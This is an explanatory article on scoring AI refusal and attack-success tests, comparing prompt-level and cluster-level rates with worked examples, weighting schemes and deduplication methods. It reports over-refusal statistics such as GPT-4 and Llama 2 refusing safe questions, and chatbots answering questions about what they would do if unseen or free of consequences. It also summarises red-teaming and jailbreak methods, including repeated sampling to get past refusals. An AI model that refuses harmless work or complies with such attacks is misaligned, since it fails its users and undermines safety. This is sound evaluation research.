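# Scoring AI safety tests by clusters of similar prompts or by individual prompts

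## Why similar prompts make a refusal rate hard to read

AI companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, like those for instructions on making a weapon. A refusal test measures how consistently a model does this. The tester sends the model a fixed list of prompts and labels each response as a refusal or not. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model refuses, or the share of responses that are refusals if the tester samples several per prompt.

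An average refusal rate is easy to interpret when every prompt requests something different, but many test sets repeat the same request in different words. A hundred prompts may contain only thirty distinct requests, some with a single wording and others with a dozen. A model that mishandles a request with a dozen wordings then scores worse than a model that mishandles a request with one, although each has one weakness. The tester therefore has to decide whether to count each prompt once or each group of similar prompts once.

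### From responses to a rate

The simplest way to label a response is a keyword rule. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) gives a rule that converts the response to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of fourteen phrases, including "I cannot", "I won't" and "As an AI". Such a rule takes almost no compute, but models also refuse in words it doesn't look for. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly.

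The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the response and assigns the label. In the same comparison, GPT-4o as judge agreed with the human labels on 94.0% of responses, compared with 77.5% for the keywords. The gap was narrower on a different set of responses, for which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reported agreement with humans of 96.3% for a judge and 90.0% for phrase matching. Judges can have their own biases, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two judges from different model families.

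Some responses are hard for anyone to label. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions and labelled the responses by hand. They used a separate category for partial refusals, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe questions when it ran with its original standing instructions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate would be about 60% if partial refusals counted. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge written rules for such cases. A disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the usable specifics counts as refusal. Similar prompts can also repeat a labelling error. If a dozen paraphrases all draw the same evasive reply, a keyword list that misses that reply will miss it all twelve times.

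A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones, where each refusal is an error and the rate is called a false refusal rate. Röttger and colleagues wrote their unsafe questions as close counterparts of the safe ones, pairing a question about how to "kill a Python process", for example, with one about killing a person. A model that refused both would be, as they put it, perfectly harmless and completely useless. One model they tested, from the French company Mistral, refused almost none of the safe questions but also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

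Developers therefore report results for harmful and benign prompts separately. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% on prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for the previous model, and lists refusals of benign requests in a separate table. Refusals of both kinds of request can rise together. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

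When the prompts are deliberate attacks, testers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of prompts that obtain the behaviour the test is meant to catch. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write half a million questions, a chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged replies to 3.7% of the questions. A model can go along with a request and still produce nothing harmful, so the attack success rate is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate.

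### Where similar prompts come from

Templates are the easiest way to produce similar prompts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot misbehave, a practice known as red teaming, and collected 38,961 attacks. Some workers reused one sentence pattern, a request for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, and changed only X and Y. This let them finish more tasks and earn more. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of all the attacks, which makes the collection narrower than its size suggests. Perez and colleagues used templates deliberately, putting the names of different groups of people into otherwise identical questions to find out which groups the chatbot discussed offensively.

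Other testers start from an original prompt, called a seed, and make variants of it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 seeds from existing sets of harmless but risky-sounding prompts and generated five paraphrases of each. They kept only paraphrases that were close to the seed in meaning but different enough in wording, and ended with about 10,000 prompts. The repetition is deliberate, because it exposes a model that accepts one wording and refuses another. Translation also multiplies a test set, producing one copy of each seed per language. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, recommended translating their own English attack questions and adapting them to each culture.

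Similar prompts also arise when writers, human or machine, reuse what worked. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues trained the question-writing model with a reward for every offensive reply it drew. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had settled on asking, in different ways, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers of adversarial test sets also often build prompts iteratively around known vulnerabilities.

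This last kind of repetition biases the attack success rate. The requests with the most copies are the ones on which some earlier model failed, so the copies raise the rate for a similar model. They would lower it for a later model whose developers have trained it against those attacks.

Some authors take precautions against similar prompts, but the problem remains in the field as a whole. Röttger and colleagues varied the vocabulary and sentence structure of their questions, citing earlier research that linked similar test cases to unstable results. Kour and colleagues deleted attacks that were too similar. Llewellyn and colleagues used a statistical test to examine fifteen sets and subsets of test prompts, including three from HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests, and found some grouping in every one.

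### Groups on record and groups found later

Some test sets record which prompts belong together. Anonto and colleagues, for example, know which seed each paraphrase came from. In other test sets nobody recorded a grouping, so an analyst has to look for one in the text afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks first and searched for themes later. They also had reviewers tag a sample of the attacks from a list of 20 topics. The reviewers often chose "Other", which suggests that a fixed list would have missed some kinds of attack. Similarly, Kour and colleagues found that the areas where their models failed crossed the boundaries of the harm categories they had defined in advance.

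If a test records the seed each prompt came from, the prompts can be grouped without an algorithm that might misplace them. But two seeds from different authors may amount to the same request, and the record will still list them separately. A recorded category may also be far too broad. Röttger and colleagues sorted their safe questions into ten types, and one of these, figurative language, covers both killing time and smashing an exam, which are different requests. For scoring, a cluster is a group of test prompts that the tester treats as versions of the same request, whether the group comes from the record or from later analysis.

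### Measuring similarity

Later analysis needs a measure of how alike two prompts are. Take three harmless ones:

1. How do I kill a Python process?
2. What command stops a running Python script?
3. How do I kill weeds in my garden?

The second prompt is a near-duplicate of the first, so similar that it tests almost the same thing. The third shares more words with the first than the second does, but it is about something else.

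An encoder is a model or formula that turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose an encoder assigns (4, 3) to the first prompt, (3, 4) to the second and (4, −3) to the third.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. It equals the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. Each of the three lists has length 5, the square root of 4² + 3². The first and second prompts have a similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96. The first and third have (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.28, and the second and third have 0.

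Clustering means sorting the prompts into groups by these numbers. Algorithms do this in different ways, but a simple rule is enough here: any two prompts whose similarity exceeds 0.5 go in the same cluster. The two Python questions therefore form one cluster, and the gardening question is in a cluster by itself.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses both Python questions and answers the one about weeds. The prompt-level rate weights each prompt equally, so it is two out of three, or 67%. To get the cluster-level rate, the tester computes a rate for each cluster and then averages those rates with equal weight. The two clusters have rates of 100% and 0%, so the cluster-level rate is 50%.

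That figure depends on how the prompts are grouped. A cruder encoder that only records which words occur in a prompt gives a similarity of 0.53 for the first and third prompts and 0.29 for the first and second. The same joining rule then puts the Python process in the same cluster as the weeds, and the cluster-level rate becomes 75%. The choice among better encoders also matters, and Kour and colleagues caution that a different embedding might have changed their results.

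### From finding failures to correcting the score

Researchers in this field began clustering prompts to find out where models fail. Ganguli and colleagues computed an embedding for each attack conversation, compressed the embeddings into a two-dimensional map, coloured each point by the attack's success and marked the clusters by hand. Attacks that sought advice on committing violence appeared to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. The map also contained groups a tester might not have thought to look for, including a small one about animal abuse. The success ratings may be unreliable, because the attackers rated their own attacks, and when other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement on what counted as a success was only poor to fair.

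Perez and colleagues sorted the roughly 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters. By reading through the clusters, they could identify particular faults, such as the chatbot going along with questions about what it would do if it could escape all consequences. But because they clustered only the failures, the clusters show what the failing questions had in common, not how many similar questions the chatbot handled well.

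Kour and colleagues, who found only these two earlier studies of the kind, pointed to that weakness. If an analyst discards the unsuccessful attacks first, an area can look vulnerable even though most attacks in it failed. Their preferred method keeps all the attacks and merges groups only when the prompts are close in meaning and the responses are about equally harmful. This suits a search for weak spots better than it suits scoring, because the outcomes helped determine the groups. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) used a simpler version of the idea, grouping red-team prompts into four clusters to see which types of attack worked on which models.

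Researchers only later used clusters to correct the score itself. Llewellyn and colleagues argue that near-duplicates add little information beyond the first prompt in a cluster, so a test that weights all prompts equally appears to contain more independent evidence than it does. They average over clusters instead of individual prompts. Their experiments used two models of 2.8 billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards, and there is still little direct evidence on the large commercial models.

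GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions that Röttger and colleagues put to it, a false refusal rate of 6.4%. Thirteen of the 16 came from just one of the test's ten types of question, a set of 25 about private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The other three came from two other types, and GPT-4 did not fully refuse any question in the remaining seven. If the test had included another 100 questions about fictional characters, and GPT-4 had refused them at the same 52% rate, the false refusal rate would have risen from 6.4% to 19.4%. The average of the ten types' own rates would have stayed at 6.4%, and the refusals would still have fallen in three types out of ten. A tester who reports one number from such a set has to choose between measuring how often the model refuses these prompts and measuring how many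 kinds of request it refuses.

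## Choosing what the score should describe

A tester can summarise the same set of refusal labels in at least six ways, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher. For example, an invented test has 200 harmful prompts in five clusters, each made up of different wordings of one request. Two models, X and Y, answer every prompt once.

| Cluster | Request | Prompts | X refuses | Y refuses |
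|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Write a phishing email | 120 | 117 (97.5%) | 102 (85%) |
| B | Forge a prescription | 40 | 36 (90%) | 34 (85%) |
| C | Plan a burglary | 20 | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) |
| D | Secretly track a former partner | 10 | 4 (40%) | 8 (80%) |
| E | Poison someone | 10 | 3 (30%) | 8 (80%) |
| All | | 200 | 174 (87.0%) | 169 (84.5%) |

X refuses almost every phishing prompt but complies with most tracking and poisoning prompts. Y refuses 80% to 85% of the prompts in every cluster.

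### Six scores from the same labels

In the formulas, the test has K clusters and N prompts. Cluster k contains nₖ prompts, of which the model refuses rₖ, so the cluster's refusal rate is pₖ = rₖ / nₖ. The number of prompts in the cluster that obtained a harmful answer is hₖ. In this example, every prompt that the model did not refuse counts as having obtained one. The share of real harmful requests that the tester expects to be of type k is qₖ, and these shares add up to 1.

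| Score | Formula | Question it answers | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level rate | Σ rₖ / N | How often does the model refuse the prompts on this list? | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Cluster-level rate | Σ pₖ / K | How often does it refuse a request, averaged over the kinds of request? | 65.5% | 83.0% |
| Use-weighted rate | Σ qₖpₖ | How often would it refuse harmful requests in the mix that people send? | 78.0% | 84.0% |
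| Lowest cluster rate | smallest pₖ | How often does it refuse the request it handles worst? | 30% | 80% |
| Share of clusters mostly refused | (clusters with pₖ > 0.5) / K | For how many kinds of request is refusal the usual response? | 60% | 100% |
| Any-failure rate | (clusters with hₖ ≥ 1) / K | For how many kinds of request does at least one wording work? | 100% | 100% |

The use-weighted row uses invented weights of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% for clusters A to E. Higher values are better in every row except the last, where they are worse.

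### Why X and Y change places

The prompt-level rate is also an average of the cluster rates, but it weights each cluster by its share of the prompts. Phishing gets 60% of the weight, and tracking and poisoning get 5% each. The cluster-level rate gives each of the five clusters 20%. X beats Y by 12.5 points on phishing, which raises X's prompt-level rate relative to Y's by 7.5 points but its cluster-level rate by only 2.5. X trails Y by 40 points on tracking and 50 on poisoning, which together lower X's relative rate by 4.5 points at the prompt level and 18 at the cluster level.

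For a single model, the difference between the two rates equals the covariance of cluster size and cluster rate, divided by the average cluster size. The covariance is the average of nₖpₖ minus the product of the average nₖ and the average pₖ. For X, the difference is (34.8 − 40 × 0.655) / 40 = 0.215, or 21.5 percentage points (87.0% versus 65.5%). For Y, it is only (33.8 − 40 × 0.83) / 40 = 0.015, because Y does about equally well on large and small clusters. X's higher rates on larger clusters could arise if its developers had trained it on well-known phishing prompts, which are also likely to have many copies in a test set.

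Medical statisticians face the same problem in cluster-randomized trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment instead of individual people. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The effect is about 1.4 for the average participant and 3 for the average cluster, and both are correct. The paper calls the cause informative cluster size, meaning that outcomes or effects depend on how large the cluster is.

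The condition is narrower for a comparison of two models. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two kinds of average give the same difference between two proportions unless that difference varies with cluster size. If X and Y had both done 20 points worse on the small clusters than on the large ones, both would have had a lower cluster-level rate, but the difference between them would have been the same at either level. Here the difference ranges from 12.5 points in X's favour in the largest cluster to 50 points in Y's favour in one of the smallest.

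A small change in the weights would also erase X's lead. If the tester moves them gradually from 60/20/10/5/5 towards 20/20/20/20/20, the models tie one eighth of the way there, when phishing still has 55% of the weight and tracking and poisoning have just under 7% each. A tester who prefers X because it scores 87.0% is relying on the mix of prompts being almost exactly right.

The choice of weights doesn't always matter this much. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genomic data, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, one of which contains 30 tasks. It ranked 40 models twice, once with equal weight for every task and once with equal weight for every category. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.988, where 1 means identical rankings. Uneven clusters are therefore a reason to compute both rates, but the rates may still agree.

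### Counting every prompt once

The prompt-level rate has an advantage over the other five scores because it needs no clustering decision. Two testers with the same labels will get the same number, even if they disagree about whether phishing and forgery are one kind of request.

The per-prompt score is also correct if the prompts are a random sample of the use that matters. Suppose a company draws 200 harmful requests at random from its own traffic and 120 of them concern phishing. The repetition then reflects what people ask for. X's 87.0% estimates the share of harmful requests that X would refuse in practice, and giving poisoning the same weight as phishing would make the estimate worse. The near-duplicates therefore belong in the score at full weight, although they still affect its margin of error.

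Most safety tests don't have prompts of this kind. The number of copies of a request depends on who wrote the templates, which seeds they paraphrased and which attacks worked on an earlier model. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that, for language-model tests in general, weighting prompts equally assumes that they represent some target distribution, meaning the full range of prompts in a given use, each as frequent as it is in that use. Testers rarely say what that distribution is, and it differs between applications, so no single set of weights can be right for all of them.

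Text classification researchers call the average over all decisions a microaverage and the average over classes a macroaverage. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* (2008) gives an example in which a system assigns 20 documents to one class, 10 of them correctly, and 100 to another, 90 of them correctly. The macroaverage of the two precisions, 50% and 90%, is 70%. The microaverage is 100 correct labels out of 120, or 83%. The textbook concludes that microaveraged results really measure performance on the large classes. By the same reasoning, X's prompt-level rate mostly measures its performance on phishing prompts.

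### Counting every cluster once

Extra copies of a request barely affect the cluster-level rate, as with GPT-4 and the questions about fictional characters, so this score suits a test whose cluster sizes only reflect how people happened to write it. A tester can also compute it from individual prompts by weighting each one by 1 / nₖ, the rule Kahan and colleagues give for trial participants.

Weighting clusters equally also assumes that forging a prescription and poisoning someone are equally important, although they may differ widely in frequency and harm. The score also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between clusters, since splitting phishing into several clusters would raise X's score.

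Small clusters make the cluster-level rate sensitive to single labels. Each of the ten poisoning prompts counts for 2% of that rate, 12 times as much as a phishing prompt. If one of X's answers to a poisoning prompt was mislabeled as a refusal, correcting the label lowers the cluster-level rate by 2 points and the prompt-level rate by half a point. The 20 prompts about tracking and poisoning together determine 40% of the cluster-level rate, which affects its error bars.

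The aim of the test can determine whether to average over prompts or over clusters. In the trials that Kahan and colleagues discuss, a hospital programme to reduce deaths should be judged by the average over patients, because the question is how many people it would save. A programme to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics may be better judged by the average over doctors, because it aims to change their habits. A company that wants to know how many harmful answers its model will give needs to weight prompts to match its traffic. A developer who wants to know whether safety training has reached every kind of request may be better served by the average over clusters, as in the prescribing example.

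A tester can also report both rates. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark for language models that combines several source data sets, reports a microaverage over all rows and a macroaverage over sources. It treats a large difference between them as a sign that the sources need a closer look. A tester who saw the difference of 21.5 points for X would open the clusters and find the problem with tracking and poisoning.

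### Weighting by expected use

If the prompts are not a sample of real use, the tester can still try to make the score reflect real use by choosing the weights. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives the general form for comparing two systems. The tester assigns each group of prompts a target weight, measures the difference between the systems within each group, and adds up the weighted differences. The weights may come from deployment logs, a policy or an explicit choice. With the invented weights in the example, the difference between X and Y is 0.4 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 − 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 50 = −6.0 points, so Y leads.

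Hait insists on keeping the target separate from the sampling. A tester may write many prompts about a rare request to measure it well, then give that group of prompts a small weight in the final score. The tester corrects each result by multiplying it by the group's target share divided by its share of the test. In the example, phishing makes up 60% of the prompts but 40% of expected use, so each phishing result gets a weight of two thirds. Each tracking or poisoning result gets a weight of two.

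Safety researchers already make this kind of adjustment. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compares how often models refuse prompts that mention different demographic groups. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so a group that appears in many toxic prompts would have a high raw refusal rate even if mentioning the group had no effect on refusals. The adjusted rate averages each group's refusal rates across toxicity levels, using the same weights for every group.

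The main difficulty is finding trustworthy weights. An outside tester may have no access to a company's logs. Logs also measure frequency, not harm, so a tester who bases the weights strictly on them may give almost no weight to very rare, very dangerous requests. Weights set by policy can correct for this, but then the score no longer predicts how often the model will refuse in practice, and the tester should say so.

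Even accurate logs only describe how people used the previous model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses what happens when users change their prompts in response to a new model. The change in average performance then has two parts, one from better or worse answers to the old prompts and one from the shift in prompts. The models' ranking can reverse if the second part has the opposite sign and is at least as large as the first. People who want harmful answers will adapt by dropping the requests that a new model refuses and repeating the ones that work.

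A tester who can't settle on one set of weights can check several. The weighted difference between two models' scores changes linearly as one mix of requests shifts toward another, so a model that leads under each of several mixes also leads under every blend of them. Hait uses this property to certify a comparison over a whole set of targets. X leads by 2.5 points if expected use matches the make-up of the test, but Y leads by 6 under the invented weights, so a tester who considers both mixes plausible can't rank the two models.

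### Scores for the weakest requests

All three averages allow good results on one request to make up for bad results on another. This is questionable in safety testing, because refusing to write a phishing email does not reduce the harm from helping someone commit a poisoning. The remaining three scores limit this offsetting in different ways.

*Raccoon* (2024), a benchmark that measures how easily an attacker can extract the hidden instructions of an application built on a language model, is a precedent for them. It summarises attack success rates in three ways: the highest rate of any attack, the average across categories of the best attack's rate in each, and the share of categories whose best attack works more than half the time. *Raccoon* sets the threshold at one half on the grounds that an attack that succeeds that often would be a security concern.

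The lowest cluster rate corresponds to the first of these. It separates X, at 30%, from Y, at 80%, more sharply than any other score in the example, and adding easy prompts to other clusters can't improve it. But it ignores the results from all other clusters, and X's score depends on just ten labels. It also tends to fall as the number of clusters grows, even for a model with no weak spot. For example, a model that refuses each prompt with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, has a 12% chance of refusing six or fewer prompts in a cluster of ten. With twenty such clusters, it has a 92% chance of scoring 60% or lower on at least one.

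A low rate may also reflect the prompts in the cluster more than the topic. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparisons between risk areas for this reason. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across areas, so they may be much harder in one area than in another. The paper accepts such a comparison as meaningful if the prompts in each area are representative of the harmful requests that users of a deployed system send. Even then, the comparison shows how often the model misbehaves in typical use, not whether it is more vulnerable to one risk in some absolute sense. Perhaps the poisoning prompts in the example are more cleverly worded than the phishing prompts. X's 30% would still be a real weakness on those ten prompts, and Y's 80% shows that another model can resist them, but these results wouldn't show that X is generally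 worse at refusing to help with poisoning than with phishing.

The share of clusters that a model mostly refuses is easy to explain, and a single extreme cluster can change it only slightly. X mostly refuses three of the five requests, and Y mostly refuses all five. The weakness of this score is that its threshold treats a cluster refused 51% of the time the same as one refused 100% of the time, although a model that gives a harmful answer to 49 of 100 poisoning prompts is not safe by any ordinary standard. Raising the threshold does not always help. If the tester requires a refusal rate above 90%, X passes in one cluster and Y in none, so X now ranks above Y.

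The any-failure rate is the strictest of the six. It suits tests concerned with an attacker who can try many wordings and needs only one to work. In the example it can't distinguish the models, because neither refuses every prompt in any cluster. The rate generally rises with the number of wordings per cluster, and one labelling error can turn a clean cluster into a failed one. A tester who uses it should at least give every request the same number of wordings.

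### What reweighting did to published rankings

Ailem and colleagues tested their argument on four general benchmarks, none of which is a safety test. In ANLI, a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most likely continuation of a described event. In CommonsenseQA, it answers multiple-choice questions, and in CNN/Daily Mail, it summarizes news stories. For each benchmark, they used 1,005 to 1,221 prompts and 8 to 14 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models are several generations old.

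The first step was to test whether the prompts were related. Two prompts counted as similar if the same models tended to succeed on both. Each model's results were then shuffled across the prompts, which kept the model's average but removed any connection between prompts. If the prompts were related, they should look more similar in the original data than in the shuffled data.

The results were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the paper compared the averages and high percentiles of the original and shuffled similarities, using three measures of similarity. Of these 27 comparisons, 16 were statistically significant, and the other 11 had p-values above 0.5. Three of the 11 could not have been significant because they used the average share of models with the same result on two prompts, which depends only on each model's total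 and so cannot change in the shuffle. A test of the whole distribution of similarities was significant every time. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the scores are continuous, the original similarities were also significantly higher than the shuffled ones.

Next they clustered the prompts by these performance lists and recomputed the scores in three ways. The first kept one representative prompt from each cluster. The second kept all the prompts but gave more weight to those far from their representative, to emphasise variety, and the third gave more weight to those close to it. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Only the first method gives every cluster equal weight. In the other two, a cluster's total weight stays proportional to its size, so a cluster with 60% of the prompts would still account for 60% of the score.

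The study also used 100,000 sets of random weights. A model's score could shift by up to 10% on ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of the sets, while there were practically no reversals on CNN/Daily Mail.

This last experiment is weaker evidence for clustering than it looks, because the random weights vary from prompt to prompt without regard to clusters. If a model answered 70% of 1,200 unrelated questions correctly, 100,000 such draws would typically spread its score over 11 or 12 points, so a shift of 10% can occur without any related prompts. The random weights are also equal on average, so a reversal in half the draws mainly indicates that the two ANLI leaders were already almost tied. The changes of up to five places under the cluster-based weights are more directly relevant. But those clusters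 were based on the models' results, not the prompts' text, and prompts on which the same models fail are often not similar in meaning.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) supports the general point with newer models. It sorts the questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and other attributes, and compares 15 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. In English, 29.5% of the model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median of their average gaps within subjects was 4.70 points. Models with similar totals often had different strengths, as X and Y do with their totals of 87.0% and 84.5%. These were again general benchmarks, and it is still unknown how often reweighting changes the order of current models on refusal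 tests.

### When two rates can be compared

Two published rates may not be comparable even if each is a sensible score. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately.

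For the first condition, they define the quantity behind an attack success rate by four things: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have and how often each occurs, what resources and access the attacker has, and how the tester combines individual attempts into a result for each goal. Changing any of these changes what the rate describes. If one company reports X's prompt-level rate of 87.0% and another reports Y's cluster-level rate of 83.0%, X appears 4 points safer. The prompts and labels are the same, but the two rates describe different things. When both are scored at the cluster level, Y is ahead by 17.5 points.

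Their main example is a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting around a model's refusals. Huang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that their own method succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and an established rival on 31%. They generated 392 responses to each prompt with their method, across 49 model settings, and used the most promising one. They generated only one response per prompt with the rival. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful 98% of the time. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't establish which method is better.

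Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling succeeds without a jailbreak. They sent 160 prompts from another jailbreaking study to a small Llama 2 chat model and sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes the output very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge. The any-failure rate works the same way, except that it combines responses to different wordings of a request instead of repeated responses to one wording. Any-failure rates from two tests are therefore comparable only if both tests allow the same number of attempts per request.

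The second condition can fail because of faulty prompts. Ten of the same 160 prompts were about political activities, and the researchers checked these against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying would have been a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly acceptable for two. Every category in that test has ten prompts, so this one makes up a sixteenth of the score at either level. In the invented test, a similar fault in the ten poisoning prompts would affect 5% of the prompt-level rate and 20% of the cluster-level rate.

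Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison between systems. The measured attack success rate is the share of all answers that the judge flags as harmful, so it includes harmless answers flagged by mistake and leaves out harmful ones the judge misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model. That report has to include the rates of missed and wrongly flagged answers, because the judge's accuracy is the same for both systems and would not reveal the problem.

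## Grouping the prompts

A real test set is usually a list of prompts without the ready-made clusters of the invented test, so the tester has to group the prompts before computing any cluster-level score. It is best to finish the grouping before looking at any model's answers, because several groupings will usually seem reasonable and a tester who knows the answers can pick the one that favours a particular model.

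### Recorded origins come first

If the data file lists a seed for each prompt, all variants of the same seed start in one cluster. Translations also start in the same cluster as their originals, because an encoder trained mostly on English may place a Zulu prompt far from its English original.

If a template varies only a detail, such as the name of the bank in a phishing request, all the prompts made from it belong in one cluster. If the blank holds the request itself, as in "How do I ___ without getting caught?", the prompts share their wording but ask for different things, so the tester should group them by what fills the blank.

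Two seeds may still amount to the same request, so the tester applies the remaining steps only to the seeds and puts each variant in its seed's cluster. This also saves work, because 2,000 seeds with five variants each form about 72 million pairs of prompts but only 2 million pairs of seeds.

Hazard categories are too broad to serve as clusters, but they can narrow the search for duplicates. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test built around requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends, groups its prompts by area of harm and type of task and looks for duplicates only within each group. This search will miss the duplicates of any prompt put in the wrong group.

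### Removing copies

The next step is to convert every prompt to lower case, remove extra spaces, and delete exact copies. Copies are common when a tester combines public test sets, because their authors borrow from one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that 25 of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a popular test set, come directly from an older one, AdvBench. If the prompts are a random sample of real use, however, the copies should stay.

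Finding lightly edited copies requires a measure of overlap. One method splits each text into overlapping sequences, such as every run of three words. It then computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences the two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. "Write a phishing email to a bank customer" and "Write a phishing email to a bank employee" each contain six three-word sequences. They share five of the seven distinct sequences, so their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71.

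Comparing every pair of texts is slow in a large collection, so MinHash replaces each text with a short list of numbers. A program runs every sequence in the text through a hash function, a formula that turns it into an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest result. The smallest number across two texts is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences, and both texts produce it only if they share that sequence. The probability that their smallest numbers match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 128 hash functions, and the fraction that match estimates the similarity.

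A companion technique, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing most pairs. The program splits each text's 128 numbers into 16 bands of eight and compares two texts only if all eight numbers match in at least one band. A pair with similarity s is compared with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶, which is 95% when s is 0.8 and 6% when s is 0.5.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, used both techniques on harmful prompts pooled from seven public sources, so that repeated prompts and lightly modified attack templates would not give too much weight to one source or style of attack. About 43,000 prompts remained after this and other filters. Their description gives no similarity threshold, although the number of remaining prompts depends on it.

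They removed the copies before setting aside 2,000 prompts for later tests, so near-copies were unlikely to end up on both sides of the split. But their main pool includes StrongREJECT, and a separate pool meant to contain unfamiliar prompts includes AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter found that these two sets overlap. Unless they also searched for copies across the two pools, some of the unfamiliar prompts may not have been new.

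After finding a group of near-copies, a tester can delete all but one or keep them together as a cluster. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt at random from each group, which cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207. The smaller test takes less compute to run, but its score depends on which prompts are kept. If a tester kept one random prompt from each cluster of the invented test, model X would still score 65.5% on average over many draws. But a single draw could only give 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and the scores would have a standard deviation of 18 points across draws. Keeping the near-copies and giving them less weight avoids this variation.

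Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, did so in a test of twelve models on 200 questions about hazardous chemistry and biology. With sequences of eight characters and a threshold of 0.80, the 66 questions about laboratory protocols, which came from one source, formed only 28 groups. The other 134 questions had no near-copies, so there were 162 groups in all. Counting each group once raised Claude Opus 4.5's non-compliance rate from 23.0% to 28.4%. This rate includes refusals and questions to which the service returned nothing.

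Jin and colleagues argue that duplication should not shift such averages in expectation. That would be true if the copies were spread at random, but they all came from one source. Judging from the figures, Opus 4.5 complied with every question that had a near-copy. Weighting the groups equally did not change the order of the twelve models on this measure.

### Which text to compare

Word overlap can't identify paraphrases. For example, "Draft a message that tricks account holders into revealing their passwords" shares no three-word sequence with either of the phishing prompts above. The tester needs embeddings to find such matches, and must first decide what text to embed.

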